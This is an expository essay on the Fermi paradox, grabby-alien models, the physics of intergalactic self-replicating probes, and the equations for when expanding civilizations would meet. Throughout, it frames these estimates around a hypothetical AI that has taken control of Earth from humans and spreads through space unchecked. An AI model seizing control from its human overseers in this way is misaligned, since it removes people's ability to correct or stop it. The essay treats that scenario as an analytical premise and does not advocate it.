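# When an expanding AI would meet another civilization: grabby aliens, the Fermi paradox and estimates of first contact

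## The question and the background it needs

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why astronomers find no trace of other technological civilizations in a universe that seems large and old enough to have produced many. Some of the research on it covers how many civilizations spread from star to star and then from galaxy to galaxy, how fast they travel, and when two of them would meet. This research also bears on when, if ever, an AI that took control of Earth from humans and spread through space would first face a power it had not itself produced.

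Such a power might act as an outside check, meaning one that the ruling AI neither created nor controls and that could force it to change its conduct. This definition excludes the AI's own offshoots, although they might give it trouble long before any alien did. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, expects great diversity among the parts of a single expansion, since nothing travels fast enough to keep them uniform. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, adds that values could drift so far over billions of years that new civilizations would in effect have replaced the old one. A breakaway colony could be a formidable opponent, but the AI would have created it. Astronomy also cannot help predict when a colony would break away, because that depends on how well the AI keeps its parts united.

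The definition also leaves out anyone too weak to compel the AI. A spreading AI might find a planet of toolmakers at roughly the human level, but Hanson expects an expansion at that stage to easily overpower less developed life in its way. He thinks that once an expansion is too large for any single disaster to end it, only another expansion of similarly advanced life should stop it. So the main candidates for an outside check are other expanding civilizations, meaning biological or machine civilizations that keep spreading to new star systems and galaxies until something stops them. The meeting time is the time from now until the frontier of a civilization from Earth touches another's. A meeting would not necessarily check the AI, since the other civilization might be weaker or might settle for a border.

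### Why models of aliens apply to an AI

The models assume very little about what is expanding. They require something that copies itself, travels and persists, and the mathematics is the same for animals, machines or a mixture. The astronomer David Kipping (2026) assumes the least in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, which models an "infection" that passes from galaxy to galaxy. Kipping deliberately names no mechanism, because guesses about advanced technology tend to look wrong later.

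Machines have been part of the subject for decades. The physicist Frank Tipler based his 1980 argument on self-copying probes with roughly human intelligence. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), the biologist Leonard Ornstein explained that machines were chosen because humanoid colonists are expensive to keep alive and die easily. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put an AI inside the self-copying payload that they imagine landing in other galaxies. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), the physicist S. Jay Olson considers Earth's own prospects and names humanity "or its successor intelligence" as the candidate for expansion.

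If anything, the models fit machines better than living settlers. Critics have pointed out that living settlers would be choosy about which worlds they settled, so a wave of settlement might leave large regions empty. Kipping thinks this matters much less for machines, which could copy themselves in places where no organism would want to live.

Hanson's argument about motive fits a single ruling AI less well. He expects expansion because a few members of a society are enough to start it, even when everyone else would rather stay at home. Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) makes the same point. One decision to launch one fast, self-copying craft is enough for expansion, so staying put requires every participant to agree. Hanson's argument requires a society competitive enough internally for members to act on their own views. An AI with complete control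 of Earth might not meet that condition, because it could forbid launches. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that some civilizations elsewhere expand, but a weaker reason to expect it of a single ruling AI, whose spread through space is a premise of the question.

### The Fermi paradox and the Hart-Tipler argument

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked something close to "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) draws on letters that three of the people present wrote in the 1980s. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. None of the three remembered Fermi doubting that aliens exist.

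Michael Hart made that stronger claim in 1975. He reasoned that if intelligent beings lived elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would have developed space travel and colonized it, as humans colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. He considered and rejected four kinds of alternative explanation: the trip is physically infeasible, they choose not to come, they have not had time to arrive, or they came but are not here now.

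Tipler strengthened the argument with self-replicating probes. He restates his case in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007), where he estimates that a probe on present-day rockets would take about 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. It would mine the asteroids there, build several copies of itself and send them to more stars, where they would do the same. The original civilization would pay only for the first probe, and every star system in the Galaxy would have one within 100 million years, or within a few million if the probes flew at a tenth of the speed of light.

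Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, estimates that a civilization could fill the Galaxy in between one million and 100 million years, while the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He also cites calculations in which the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is 1.9 billion years older than the Earth, so a civilization that arose on a typical one and developed at the human pace would have had time to cross the Galaxy many times over.

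Gray objects that the argument holds only if interstellar travel is feasible, the Galaxy fills quickly, the Earth is among the colonized worlds, and the colonies last for millions or billions of years. Gray also thinks the lack of detected radio signals proves very little, because wide surveys had covered only 0.3 gigahertz of a microwave window that runs from 1 to 10 gigahertz. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016) replies that the problem, whatever anyone calls it, remains the central one for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

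Both can be right, because a lack of radio signals is different from a lack of visible large-scale engineering. Gray's point about radio is a good one, since civilizations that only broadcast could easily have gone unnoticed. But radio surveys matter little for expanding civilizations. The relevant evidence is that nobody has dismantled Jupiter or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, and that astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by lifeless physical processes. Although Hanson grants that much smaller colonies in the asteroid belt could be hard to detect, a thorough conversion of the solar system would not be hard to see.

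Hart and Tipler's argument concerned the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg extend it to other galaxies, noting that a trip between galaxies differs from a trip between stars mainly in taking longer. A probe that can lie inert between stars can probably also do so between galaxies. The absence of visitors from other galaxies then also needs explaining. If the Milky Way is otherwise empty, an AI from Earth would be most likely to meet civilizations from those galaxies.

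### The Great Filter and the quiet civilizations

Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter becomes an expanding civilization. The steps he lists are a suitable star system, the first self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and then expansion. Biologists and engineers have plausible accounts of how each step could happen without extraordinary luck. If all these accounts were correct, the sky should look inhabited, so at least one step must be far harder than it appears.

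The location of the hard step matters greatly to humans. If it lies in the past, at the origin of life for example, Earth has already been lucky and nothing follows about what comes next. If it lies ahead, civilizations like humanity's almost always fail before they spread. Hanson therefore regards the discovery of independent life elsewhere as bad news, because the easier it was to get this far, the more of the filter must remain. An AI that replaced its makers and then expanded would have passed the whole filter, however badly its makers fared. The total size of the filter determines how many other expanding civilizations there are to meet, while its position affects whether an AI from Earth ever becomes one.

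In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues divide civilizations by how easily astronomers could notice them. "Loud" civilizations expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they hold. "Quiet" ones lack at least one of these traits. The "grabby" civilizations in their model are a simplified version of loud ones. They expand at one constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent independent rivals from arising there and do not die out.

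Quiet civilizations could be common without anyone on Earth knowing, so estimates of their number are imprecise. Loud ones would be conspicuous, so a natural-looking sky limits how common they can be. That limit is useful because loud civilizations are also the ones that could block an AI's expansion. The exception is a civilization that expanded quickly without leaving a visible mark. It would count as quiet and the limit would not apply to it, but it could still block an AI's expansion.

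### Distance and time in an expanding universe

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, which is young compared with the lifespans of its stars. The Sun will last about 10 billion years. Hanson and colleagues note that 95% of stars last longer, some roughly two thousand times as long. According to their summary page, Grabby Aliens, the average star lasts more than five trillion years. If planets around small, long-lived stars can produce civilizations, then nearly all the opportunities for new civilizations to arise are still to come.

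Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can be influenced only from within its past light cone, the set of all places and times from which something moving at light speed or slower could have reached it. Its future light cone is the set of places and times it can still affect. Telescopes mostly see the outer surface of the past cone, so a galaxy whose light took a billion years to arrive appears as it was a billion years ago. If a civilization there began to spread at close to light speed half a billion years ago, it would now be about halfway to Earth and still invisible to us. Hanson's claim that no expansion of this kind has begun therefore applies only to the past light cone, and such expansions may have begun outside it.

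Space is also expanding. Gravity holds together planets, galaxies and small groups such as the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way and 54 companions, but the distances between such groups grow. Cosmologists write the size of the universe relative to today as a scale factor, *a*(*t*), which equals 1 now and was smaller in the past. Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor. This is distance measured on a grid that stretches with the universe, so galaxies stay at nearly fixed positions. Large distances are usually given in gigaparsecs, each equal to 3.26 billion light-years.

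Light slows down on this grid as the grid stretches. When the universe was half its present scale, light covered two comoving light-years in a year; when the universe is twice its present scale, light will cover half of one. To get rid of this complication cosmologists use conformal time, which Hanson and colleagues treat as the time coordinate of their model. This model time, τ, adds up small steps of ordinary time, each divided by the scale factor at that moment:

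τ = ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*)

Light covers equal comoving distances in equal intervals on this clock, and so does the frontier of a civilization that keeps a constant speed *v* relative to the galaxies it passes. A coasting spacecraft would not, because the expansion of space gradually slows it. Hanson and colleagues compare the frontier to an aeroplane rather than a thrown ball, because the civilization stops, gathers resources and sets off again at full speed.

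The reward for changing clocks is that meetings become simple geometry. Take two civilizations a comoving distance *D* apart that begin to expand at model times τ₁ and τ₂, the second starting before the first has reached it. If nobody else gets in between, their frontiers touch at

τ = ½ (τ₁ + τ₂ + *D*/*v*)

and the scale factor then converts the answer back into years.

Some pairs never meet. The expansion of the universe began to speed up about 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and in the standard cosmological model it is approaching a steady rate at which lengths double every 12 billion years. Each further year then adds less model time than the one before. Ord calculates that model time from the Big Bang to the infinite future totals only 62.9 billion years, about three quarters of which has passed. If the formula gives a meeting time later than that total, the two frontiers never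 touch. The same cutoff sets the limits of the reachable universe, the galaxies that something leaving now can still reach.

*Expanding Confusion*, by Davis and Lineweaver, shows that astronomers routinely observe galaxies that have always receded faster than light, and that it is a mistake to place the cutoff where recession exceeds light speed. Ord also warns that the standard cosmological model is not settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating and slowed as it did in the past, the model would have no time limit, and any two civilizations that kept expanding would each eventually meet another civilization.

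### What every estimate needs

The first input is expansion speed. It enters the formula directly and also affects how much warning anyone gets, since a frontier moving at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the light that reveals it. In most models, every civilization expands at the same speed. Olson justifies this by arguing that the difficulty of launching spacecraft rises sharply over a fairly narrow range of speeds, so ambitious civilizations should all end up near the same limit.

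The rate of origins determines how far away the nearest neighbours are likely to be. Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) defines it as the number of expanding civilizations that appear per unit of comoving volume per unit of time. The rate combines the supply of habitable planets, the odds of biological evolution, and the technology and behaviour that lead to expansion, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the subject.

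The timing of origins is separate from the number of civilizations, because the same number could appear early, late or evenly spread over time. A civilization's origin date is when it begins to expand. Kipping assumes that origins occur at a constant rate after some earliest possible start. Hanson and colleagues assume that the chance of a civilization having arisen in a given region grows as a power of time, so origins are rare at first and become frequent later.

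Finally, an estimate needs a way to reason from humanity's own position, because nobody has observed another civilization and the only data are that humans exist, at this date, under a natural-looking sky. Hanson and colleagues treat the present date as a typical draw from the origin dates of grabby civilizations, whether or not humanity ever becomes one. Others start from more general rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in some reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one gives a hypothesis more weight in proportion to how many observers like oneself it implies. Kipping shows that the two can lead to very different conclusions about a universe that expanding civilizations have almost filled. Under SSA, the fact that humans find themselves in an empty region is hardly evidence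 against such a universe, provided that a few empty regions with observers remain. Under SIA, such a universe becomes less credible because it has so little room left for observers like humans.

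## How fast and how far an expanding AI could travel

Known physics constrains travel speed more directly than any other input to the meeting-time formula. Nobody has built anything like an intergalactic probe, so the estimates come from working out which machines the laws of physics allow. The most detailed attempt is still the design that Armstrong and Sandberg published in 2013. They assume that people will eventually copy anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Since cells copy themselves and brains think, these assumptions imply that self-copying machines and artificial intelligence are achievable. Machines that build more machines could then complete a project of any size, given enough energy and time.

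### The launch design

The probe must deliver a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and much else from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and its manipulator arms. They model it on the acorn, a solar-powered device that weighs about a gram at its smallest and builds a large factory for making more acorns. Data would take up almost no room, since one gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold about twenty times all the human data that existed when they wrote. The 30-gram figure is a guess, and they also consider an upper limit of 500 tonnes, taken from a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 using far more conservative assumptions about technology.

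A replicator that arrives at most of the speed of light has to stop, and it has to bring the means of stopping along. Armstrong and Sandberg use rockets for this. The relativistic rocket equation gives the mass:

*v*/*c* = tanh(*u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁))

The fuel a rocket needs for braking follows from the relativistic rocket equation, *v* = tanh(*u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)), where *v* is the speed the rocket must lose and *u* is the speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of light speed, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses before and after braking. "Eternity in Six Hours" gives *u* = 0.0843 for fusion. The inverse tanh of 0.8 is 1.0986, so braking from 80% of light speed requires a mass ratio whose logarithm is 1.0986/0.0843 = 13.03, or a ratio of about 457,000. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of about 14 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel.

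Under the rocket equation, the fuel a probe needs for braking rises steeply with its speed. Braking from 50% of light speed requires a mass ratio of about 676, the square root of the ratio for 80%, so a fusion probe could weigh only 20 kilograms. To brake from 99%, it would have to weigh more than a billion tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each speed to a fuel: a 35-tonne fission probe at 50% of light speed, a 15-tonne fusion probe at 80%, and a 5-kilogram probe at 99% that brakes with antimatter.

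Launching so many probes takes the power output of a star. To collect it, Armstrong and Sandberg describe taking Mercury apart and turning half its mass into mirrors that orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and catch nearly all of its light. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power lifts material into space, and each load takes five years to process and put in place. At these rates, each square kilometre of collector lifts enough material in five years to build more than 600 others, so about six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. If processing took 50 years instead of five, the job would take at most about three centuries.

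"Eternity in Six Hours" rules out rockets for the launch, because a rocket uses most of its fuel to push the rest of its fuel. Fixed accelerators, such as long rows of magnetic coils, can launch the probe without travelling with it. A 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, more than two years of human energy use at Ord's figure of 12 trillion watts. At that speed 762 million galaxies are in range, and sending two probes to each, in case one hits something, takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules in total. If the mirrors deliver a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and the launchers pass on half of that to the probes, collecting this energy takes 21,600 seconds, the six hours of the title. The versions with other fuels need less.

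The six-hour figure measures energy and is a poor guide to how long the launches would take. Sending 1.5 billion probes in that time would mean about 70,000 launches a second. The accelerators would also be huge. A probe accelerating at 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun to reach 80% of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg don't specify a launcher but point to the many proposals in the literature. More recently, *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) explores whether pulsars, the fast-spinning remnants of dead stars, could accelerate small electrically charged probes and spare a civilization the expense of an accelerator.

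The energy required is also proportional to the replicator's mass. If replicators weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the fusion version would need 11,400 years of solar output, and each probe would weigh about 230 million tonnes.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending a probe directly to every galaxy, whereas earlier writers mostly imagined settlers moving from one star to the next. Their approach is possible because launching a probe to a distant galaxy takes no more energy than launching one to a near galaxy, though the trip takes longer. On arrival, the replicator builds its own mirrors and sends copies to the surrounding stars, so that two or three generations can claim nearly every star. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) similarly describes the spread of such machines as an exponential search limited only by a shortage of resources.

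### Where the expansion of space sets the limit

Only 16.5 billion years of model time remain, so nothing that leaves here now, not even light, can ever get further than 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord estimates that this reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies.

A coasting probe falls well short of that limit. Each time the universe doubles in scale, the probe's momentum relative to the galaxies around it halves. A probe that leaves at 80% of light speed will pass nearby galaxies at 55% once the universe has doubled, about 11 billion years from now. One that leaves at 50% will have slowed to 28%, and one that leaves at 99% will have slowed only to 96%.

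Ord shows that if a frontier refuels along the way and so keeps its speed, its reach is proportional to that speed. At a constant 80% of light speed, it gets 80% as far as light does. *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, puts the limit for light at 4,740 megaparsecs, or 15.5 billion light-years. This is a little lower than Ord's figure because it is based on older measurements of the universe. Armstrong and Sandberg used the same measurements, so this is the better figure to compare with their 2013 results for coasting probes.

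| Launch speed | Coasting probe: distance (billion light-years) | Coasting probe: bright galaxies in range | Refuelling frontier: distance (billion light-years) | Refuelling frontier: bright galaxies in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | 7.7 | about 800 million |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 762 million | 12.4 | about 3.3 billion |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 15.3 | about 6.2 billion |

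These counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only galaxies at least about three quarters as luminous as the Milky Way.

Refuelling helps most at lower speeds. A frontier that maintains half of light speed by refuelling ends up slightly further out than a probe that launches at 80% of light speed and coasts. The frontier need not stop at every galaxy. Over a stage of 300 million light-years begun today, a probe launched at 80% slows only to about 79%, so a few dozen stages would keep most of the advantage. Ord expects the stops to matter little because the flights between them last millions of years. The meeting-time formula assumes a refuelling frontier. A coasting probe would do nearly as well for a neighbour two or three billion light-years away, but for distant neighbours the formula would give meeting times much too early for a coasting probe.

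Armstrong and Sandberg also apply their equations in reverse, to probes travelling towards Earth. A probe that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could already have arrived from any of 2.6 million bright galaxies. For a probe that left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million.

### What delay costs

Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, a tiny share of the 20 billion that are reachable now. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. These percentages hold for almost any travel speed above 2% of the speed of light. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group will still be reachable.

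An expanding AI would have good reason to get its engineering right before it left. The volume it could reach grows with the cube of its speed, so going from 80% to 81% of light speed would make up for a wait of nearly 200 million years. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds a related advantage in expanding slowly through the neighbourhood first, because the resources gained there allow faster flights to distant places.

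Waiting to expand is less attractive when there are rivals. Sandberg finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. Against an alien civilization, the loss from waiting would be gradual. The meeting formula implies that if both frontiers move at 80% of light speed, each million years that one side delays moves the eventual border about 400,000 light-years closer to that side's home. This is small next to a separation of billions of light-years, so a delay of a million years would hardly matter.

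### Dust

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest assumptions in their design. They imagine the probe flying without a shield and surviving any impact up to 800 kilojoules, roughly a grenade blast. At 99% of light speed, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy. A probe with frontal area *A* that travels a distance *d* through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume will on average hit *dA*ρ of them. The number of probes it takes for one to be expected to get through is then

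*R* = e^(*dA*ρ)

For the longest flights at 99% of light speed, they calculate *R* = 30.7 and send 40 probes to each galaxy. The text gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but this must be a mistake for gigaparsecs. Their reach table lists 4.09 billion parsecs, and a distance of 4.09 megaparsecs would make *R* barely above 1.

"Eternity in Six Hours" also describes 40 probes as enough to guarantee an arrival, which is too optimistic. If each probe has a 1-in-31 chance of arriving from the greatest distances, all 40 would fail about a quarter of the time. Being 99% sure of an arrival would take about 140 probes. That is still feasible, since it would raise the energy needed for the antimatter version from 2.3 hours of sunlight to about eight.

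More dust would be a bigger problem, because *R* grows exponentially with the amount of dust. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that with ten times as many large grains, getting beyond the Local Group would become difficult. Their formula does not seem to support this. Ten times the dust over a tenth of the distance leaves *R* unchanged, so 31 probes would still be enough for a galaxy 1.3 billion light-years away. The formula also uses today's dust density for the whole flight, although the expansion of space will thin the dust.

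The assumed frontal area is harder to accept. Armstrong and Sandberg assume one square centimetre, with the probe shaped like a needle until it has to brake. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram antimatter probe would be 50 metres long, which is conceivable, but a 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would need a shield or some way of clearing its path.

Research on shields mostly concerns much shorter and slower trips. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculate that at 20% of light speed, dust would wear away half a millimetre of the surface before the craft had passed through a sixth of the gas on the way to Alpha Centauri. Bailer-Jones (2026), in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, concludes from the same simulations that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz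 should protect a craft at 5% to 10% of light speed from all but the largest grains. Nobody has done the experiment at those speeds. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) notes that closer to light speed even the theory is missing, and a thick, heavy shield in front may be unavoidable. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) describes a layer of ice that refrigerated tubes constantly regrow as the dust wears it down. A magnetic field would deflect the gas once a thin layer of material had stripped the atoms of their electrons.

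Space between galaxies contains much less gas and dust. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, recommend keeping a craft below roughly two thirds of light speed inside a galaxy but think far higher speeds are possible outside. The main obstacle there is the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, whose drag is negligible up to at least 99% of light speed. The hardest part of the journey may therefore be leaving the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching straight from the Sun might not work, and suggest staging points several thousand light-years outside the Galaxy. Reaching them would add very little time to a journey of billions of years.

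### Braking

Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket burns deuterium and tritium, but they do not discuss the tritium's decay. Half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so almost none would be left after a thousand years. Helium-3 could replace the tritium. Like deuterium, it is stable, and fusing the two releases slightly more energy. Bailer-Jones adds that the products of this reaction all carry an electric charge, so a magnetic nozzle can direct them backwards, which it cannot do with the neutrons from tritium fusion. Uranium-235 lasts longer than tritium, with a half-life of about 700 million years, but a fission probe would still lose more than half its fuel on a flight of a billion years.

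The speed of the exhaust matters even more. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 8.4% of light speed assumes that nearly all the fusion energy goes into the exhaust. Bailer-Jones describes two more detailed designs. A reactor that heats deuterium might reach an exhaust speed of 5% of light speed, and Daedalus, a starship the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, would have reached 3.3%. By the rocket equation, an exhaust speed of 5% would increase the probe's mass from 14 tonnes to about 100,000 tonnes, and the energy the programme needs from six hours of the Sun's output to about five years. The Daedalus exhaust would increase them to nearly nine billion tonnes and almost 400,000 years.

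Even a delay of 400,000 years would not defeat the plan, since Ord estimates that it would lose less than 0.01% of the reachable galaxies. An AI could also travel at half the speed of light. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from that speed with the Daedalus exhaust takes a probe of about 500 tonnes. The design fails if the exhaust is slow and the replicator is heavy. With 500-tonne replicators and the Daedalus exhaust, the probes for 80% of light speed would together weigh about a tenth as much as the Sun.

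A probe could instead brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire whose field pushes against the thin charged gas in space. Armstrong and Sandberg leave such sails out to stay conservative. Bailer-Jones finds that they could slow a craft significantly, but they would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, which makes them useless for very light probes. They could help a heavy replicator much more. If a sail weighing as much as a 500-tonne replicator could stop it from 80% of light speed, each probe would weigh 1,000 tonnes instead of 230 million, and the energy needed would drop from 11,400 years of sunlight to about 17 days. Nobody has shown that a sail could do this, especially in the even thinner gas outside galaxies, but if one could, the plan may depend less on a 30-gram replicator than it seems to.

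### Lasting the journey and copying faithfully

Voyager 1 has been flying for nearly 50 years, and Bailer-Jones expects it to stop working within a few more. A probe on a direct flight to a distant galaxy would have to work after billions of years. High speed helps a little, since at 80% of light speed only 60% as much time passes on board. Ord lists toughness, self-repair and redundancy as ways to survive such a trip. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on keeping the contents inert for the whole flight, which is plausible for a block of diamond that stores data but less convincing for a rocket engine that has to start perfectly after a few billion years in the cold.

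An inert probe would also miss its target. The senders see a distant galaxy as it was billions of years ago, and it will keep moving for billions more before the probe arrives. Even a galaxy drifting at a thousandth of light speed would move millions of light-years in that time, so the probe would have to turn on occasionally to correct its course.

Travelling in shorter stages makes all of this easier. Neighbouring bright galaxies are about 13 million light-years apart on average, so an AI that refuelled along the way could use machines that last for tens of millions of years. That is still far longer than anything people have built could last, but the longest direct flights would need machines that last a hundred times longer.

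Expanding in stages requires more generations of copying than flying directly to each destination. With direct flights, at most two steps of settlement separate the original civilization from any of its colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg think this leaves little opportunity for evolution and makes it more reasonable to expect a single civilization to keep its colonies' motives alike. A frontier that advanced in a few dozen stages would have a few dozen generations, and one that stopped at every galaxy would have hundreds. Copying errors look manageable, because a replicator could carry many spare copies of its instructions and compare them. Changes of purpose are harder to prevent, because an AI that runs its industry in a new galaxy for millions of years could come to act differently even if its instructions were copied perfectly.

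Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that machines that copy themselves without restraint could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy, and thought advanced civilizations might avoid building them for that reason. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) predicts that autonomous AI industry will settle space in place of migrating organisms. It acknowledges the warning as an important objection but argues that settlement does not require unlimited copying. The direct-flight plan does not require it either, since each arrival needs to make only as many copies as there are stars to visit.

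### How much speed matters to a meeting

Designs closer to present technology are much slower. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) estimates that fusion rockets could theoretically reach 12% of light speed and tiny laser-driven sails 20%, and it questions the motive for settling the Galaxy more than the means. Bailer-Jones considers even these speeds well beyond current abilities. Laser fusion has so far released about one ten-thousandth of the energy per fuel pellet that the Daedalus fusion rocket design needs. The laboratory that first got more energy out of a pellet than its laser put in fired one or two pellets a day, while Daedalus would burn 250 a second. A laser sail cannot brake at its destination, so it could not start a colony on its own.

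These limits are weak evidence about what an AI could do after a million years of research, a delay that would barely reduce how far it could travel. But nobody has a detailed design for stopping a spacecraft that is moving at 80% of light speed, and a fair range for the speed of a frontier is from about 10% of light speed to almost 100%. Hanson and colleagues narrow the range by inferring the speed from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky.

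Where a civilization's speed falls in that range affects when it would meet another, and whether it would at all. Suppose two civilizations four billion light-years apart set out today, each with a refuelling frontier. At 80% of light speed they would meet in about 2.7 billion years, and at 50% in about 4.6 billion. At 10% they would never meet, because they would need 20 billion years of model time and only 16.5 billion remain. Two civilizations starting now at that speed would meet only if they were within 3.3 billion light-years of each other.

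## How a few starting points fill the universe

The meeting-time formula depends on the distance to the neighbour, which nobody knows. Researchers instead assume a rate at which expanding civilizations appear and a speed at which they spread, and calculate the filled fraction, the share of the universe's galaxies that such civilizations have reached by a given date. An AI leaving Earth would meet others fairly soon if the filled fraction is already high, but might never meet anyone if it is tiny.

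### The filling equation

Suppose that expanding civilizations start at random places, independently of one another, and that each grows as a sphere at the same speed *v*. To find the filled fraction at time *t*, pick any galaxy and work backwards. A civilization that started at an earlier time *t*′ has reached the galaxy if it started within a comoving distance of *v*(τ − τ′), where τ and τ′ are the model times at *t* and *t*′. The possible starting places form a ball around the galaxy, with volume

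*V*(*t*′, *t*) = (4π/3) × [*v*(τ − τ′)]³

Multiplying the rate of origins at each earlier time, *f*(*t*′), by the volume of the ball, and adding up over all those times, gives the expected number of starting points whose frontier has had time to arrive:

*X*(*t*) = ∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′

Random, independent events work like raindrops on paving stones. If *X* drops fall on each stone on average, the chance that a given stone is still dry is e^(−*X*). The chance that no frontier has reached the galaxy is the same, so

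filled fraction = 1 − e^(−*X*)

The universe is half full when *X* is 0.69, 63% full when *X* is 1 and 99.9% full when *X* is 6.9.

This count includes some civilizations that start inside territory another has already taken, but Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* explains why they don't affect the result. Cosmologists had met the same problem with bubbles of a new phase spreading through the early universe, and they allowed "virtual bubbles" to form inside real ones. A virtual bubble grows no faster than the real bubble around it, so it stays inside and adds nothing to the total. This method fails if civilizations expand at different speeds, because a fast virtual civilization could escape from a slow real one. Olson handles mixed speeds with a longer set of equations.

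The equation also treats galaxies as evenly spread, which is roughly true only at scales above about 250 million light-years. It therefore works best when expanding civilizations are rare enough to grow past that size before they meet.

*X* depends on the cube of the civilizations' speed, so those that travel at a tenth of the speed must be a thousand times as common to fill the universe equally well.

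### Olson's appearance histories

Olson writes the rate of origins as *f*(*t*) = α*F*(*t*), where *F* describes how the rate rises and falls over cosmic time and α sets its overall size. Astronomy gives some guidance on *F* and almost none on α.

In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2015) bases *F* on the history of planet formation. Star formation peaked when the universe was three billion years old and has fallen tenfold since. Rocky planets need heavy elements from earlier stars, so their formation lags behind star formation. Olson assumes that an Earth-like planet can produce an expanding civilization only when it is between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, so these civilizations very rarely arise before the universe is about 7.5 billion years old.

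Two further histories add gamma-ray bursts, explosions that could strip a planet's ozone layer and set evolution back. In both, a planet counts only if it has gone 200 million years without a harmful burst. One follows the observed decline in bursts over time. In the other, early bursts are far more frequent. Olson includes this history as a stress test and does not consider it realistic.

If nobody ever expands, civilizations reach the human stage on average 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang in the history without bursts, 15.6 billion in the one that tracks observed bursts, and 17.1 billion in the extreme one. The spread around each average is a little over five billion years. Humanity, which arises at 13.75 billion years in this model, is slightly early in all three histories but not unusually early.

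Expanding civilizations change these dates by filling empty galaxies where later civilizations could have arisen. The number of human-stage arrivals at each date is then proportional to *F* multiplied by the unfilled share of the universe. When expanding civilizations are more common or spread faster, empty galaxies run out sooner and the average arrival is earlier, so with enough of these civilizations, humanity arrives later than average.

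Olson has no independent way to estimate α, and so assumes how late humanity is and solves for the α that would produce that lateness. This is an anthropic argument and needs its own defence. The table gives the results for the history that tracks observed bursts. The filled fractions follow from Olson's figures and the filling equation.

| Humanity's assumed arrival | Filled fraction today | Expected number visible at 10% of light speed | At 50% | At 90% |
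|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the average date | about 6% | 57 | 0.40 | 0.021 |
| One standard deviation late | about 41% | 520 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
| Two standard deviations late | about 84% | 1,800 | 13 | 0.68 |

The rates behind these numbers are very low. In the middle row, at half the speed of light, one expanding civilization appears every billion years in a volume of 250 cubic billion light-years, equal to a sphere almost four billion light-years in radius.

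The choice of history affects the required rate much more than it affects what astronomers should see. If humanity arrived at the average date and civilizations travel at half the speed of light, the extreme history requires about 30 times the rate of the history without bursts, but the expected number of visible civilizations rises only from 0.24 to 0.75.

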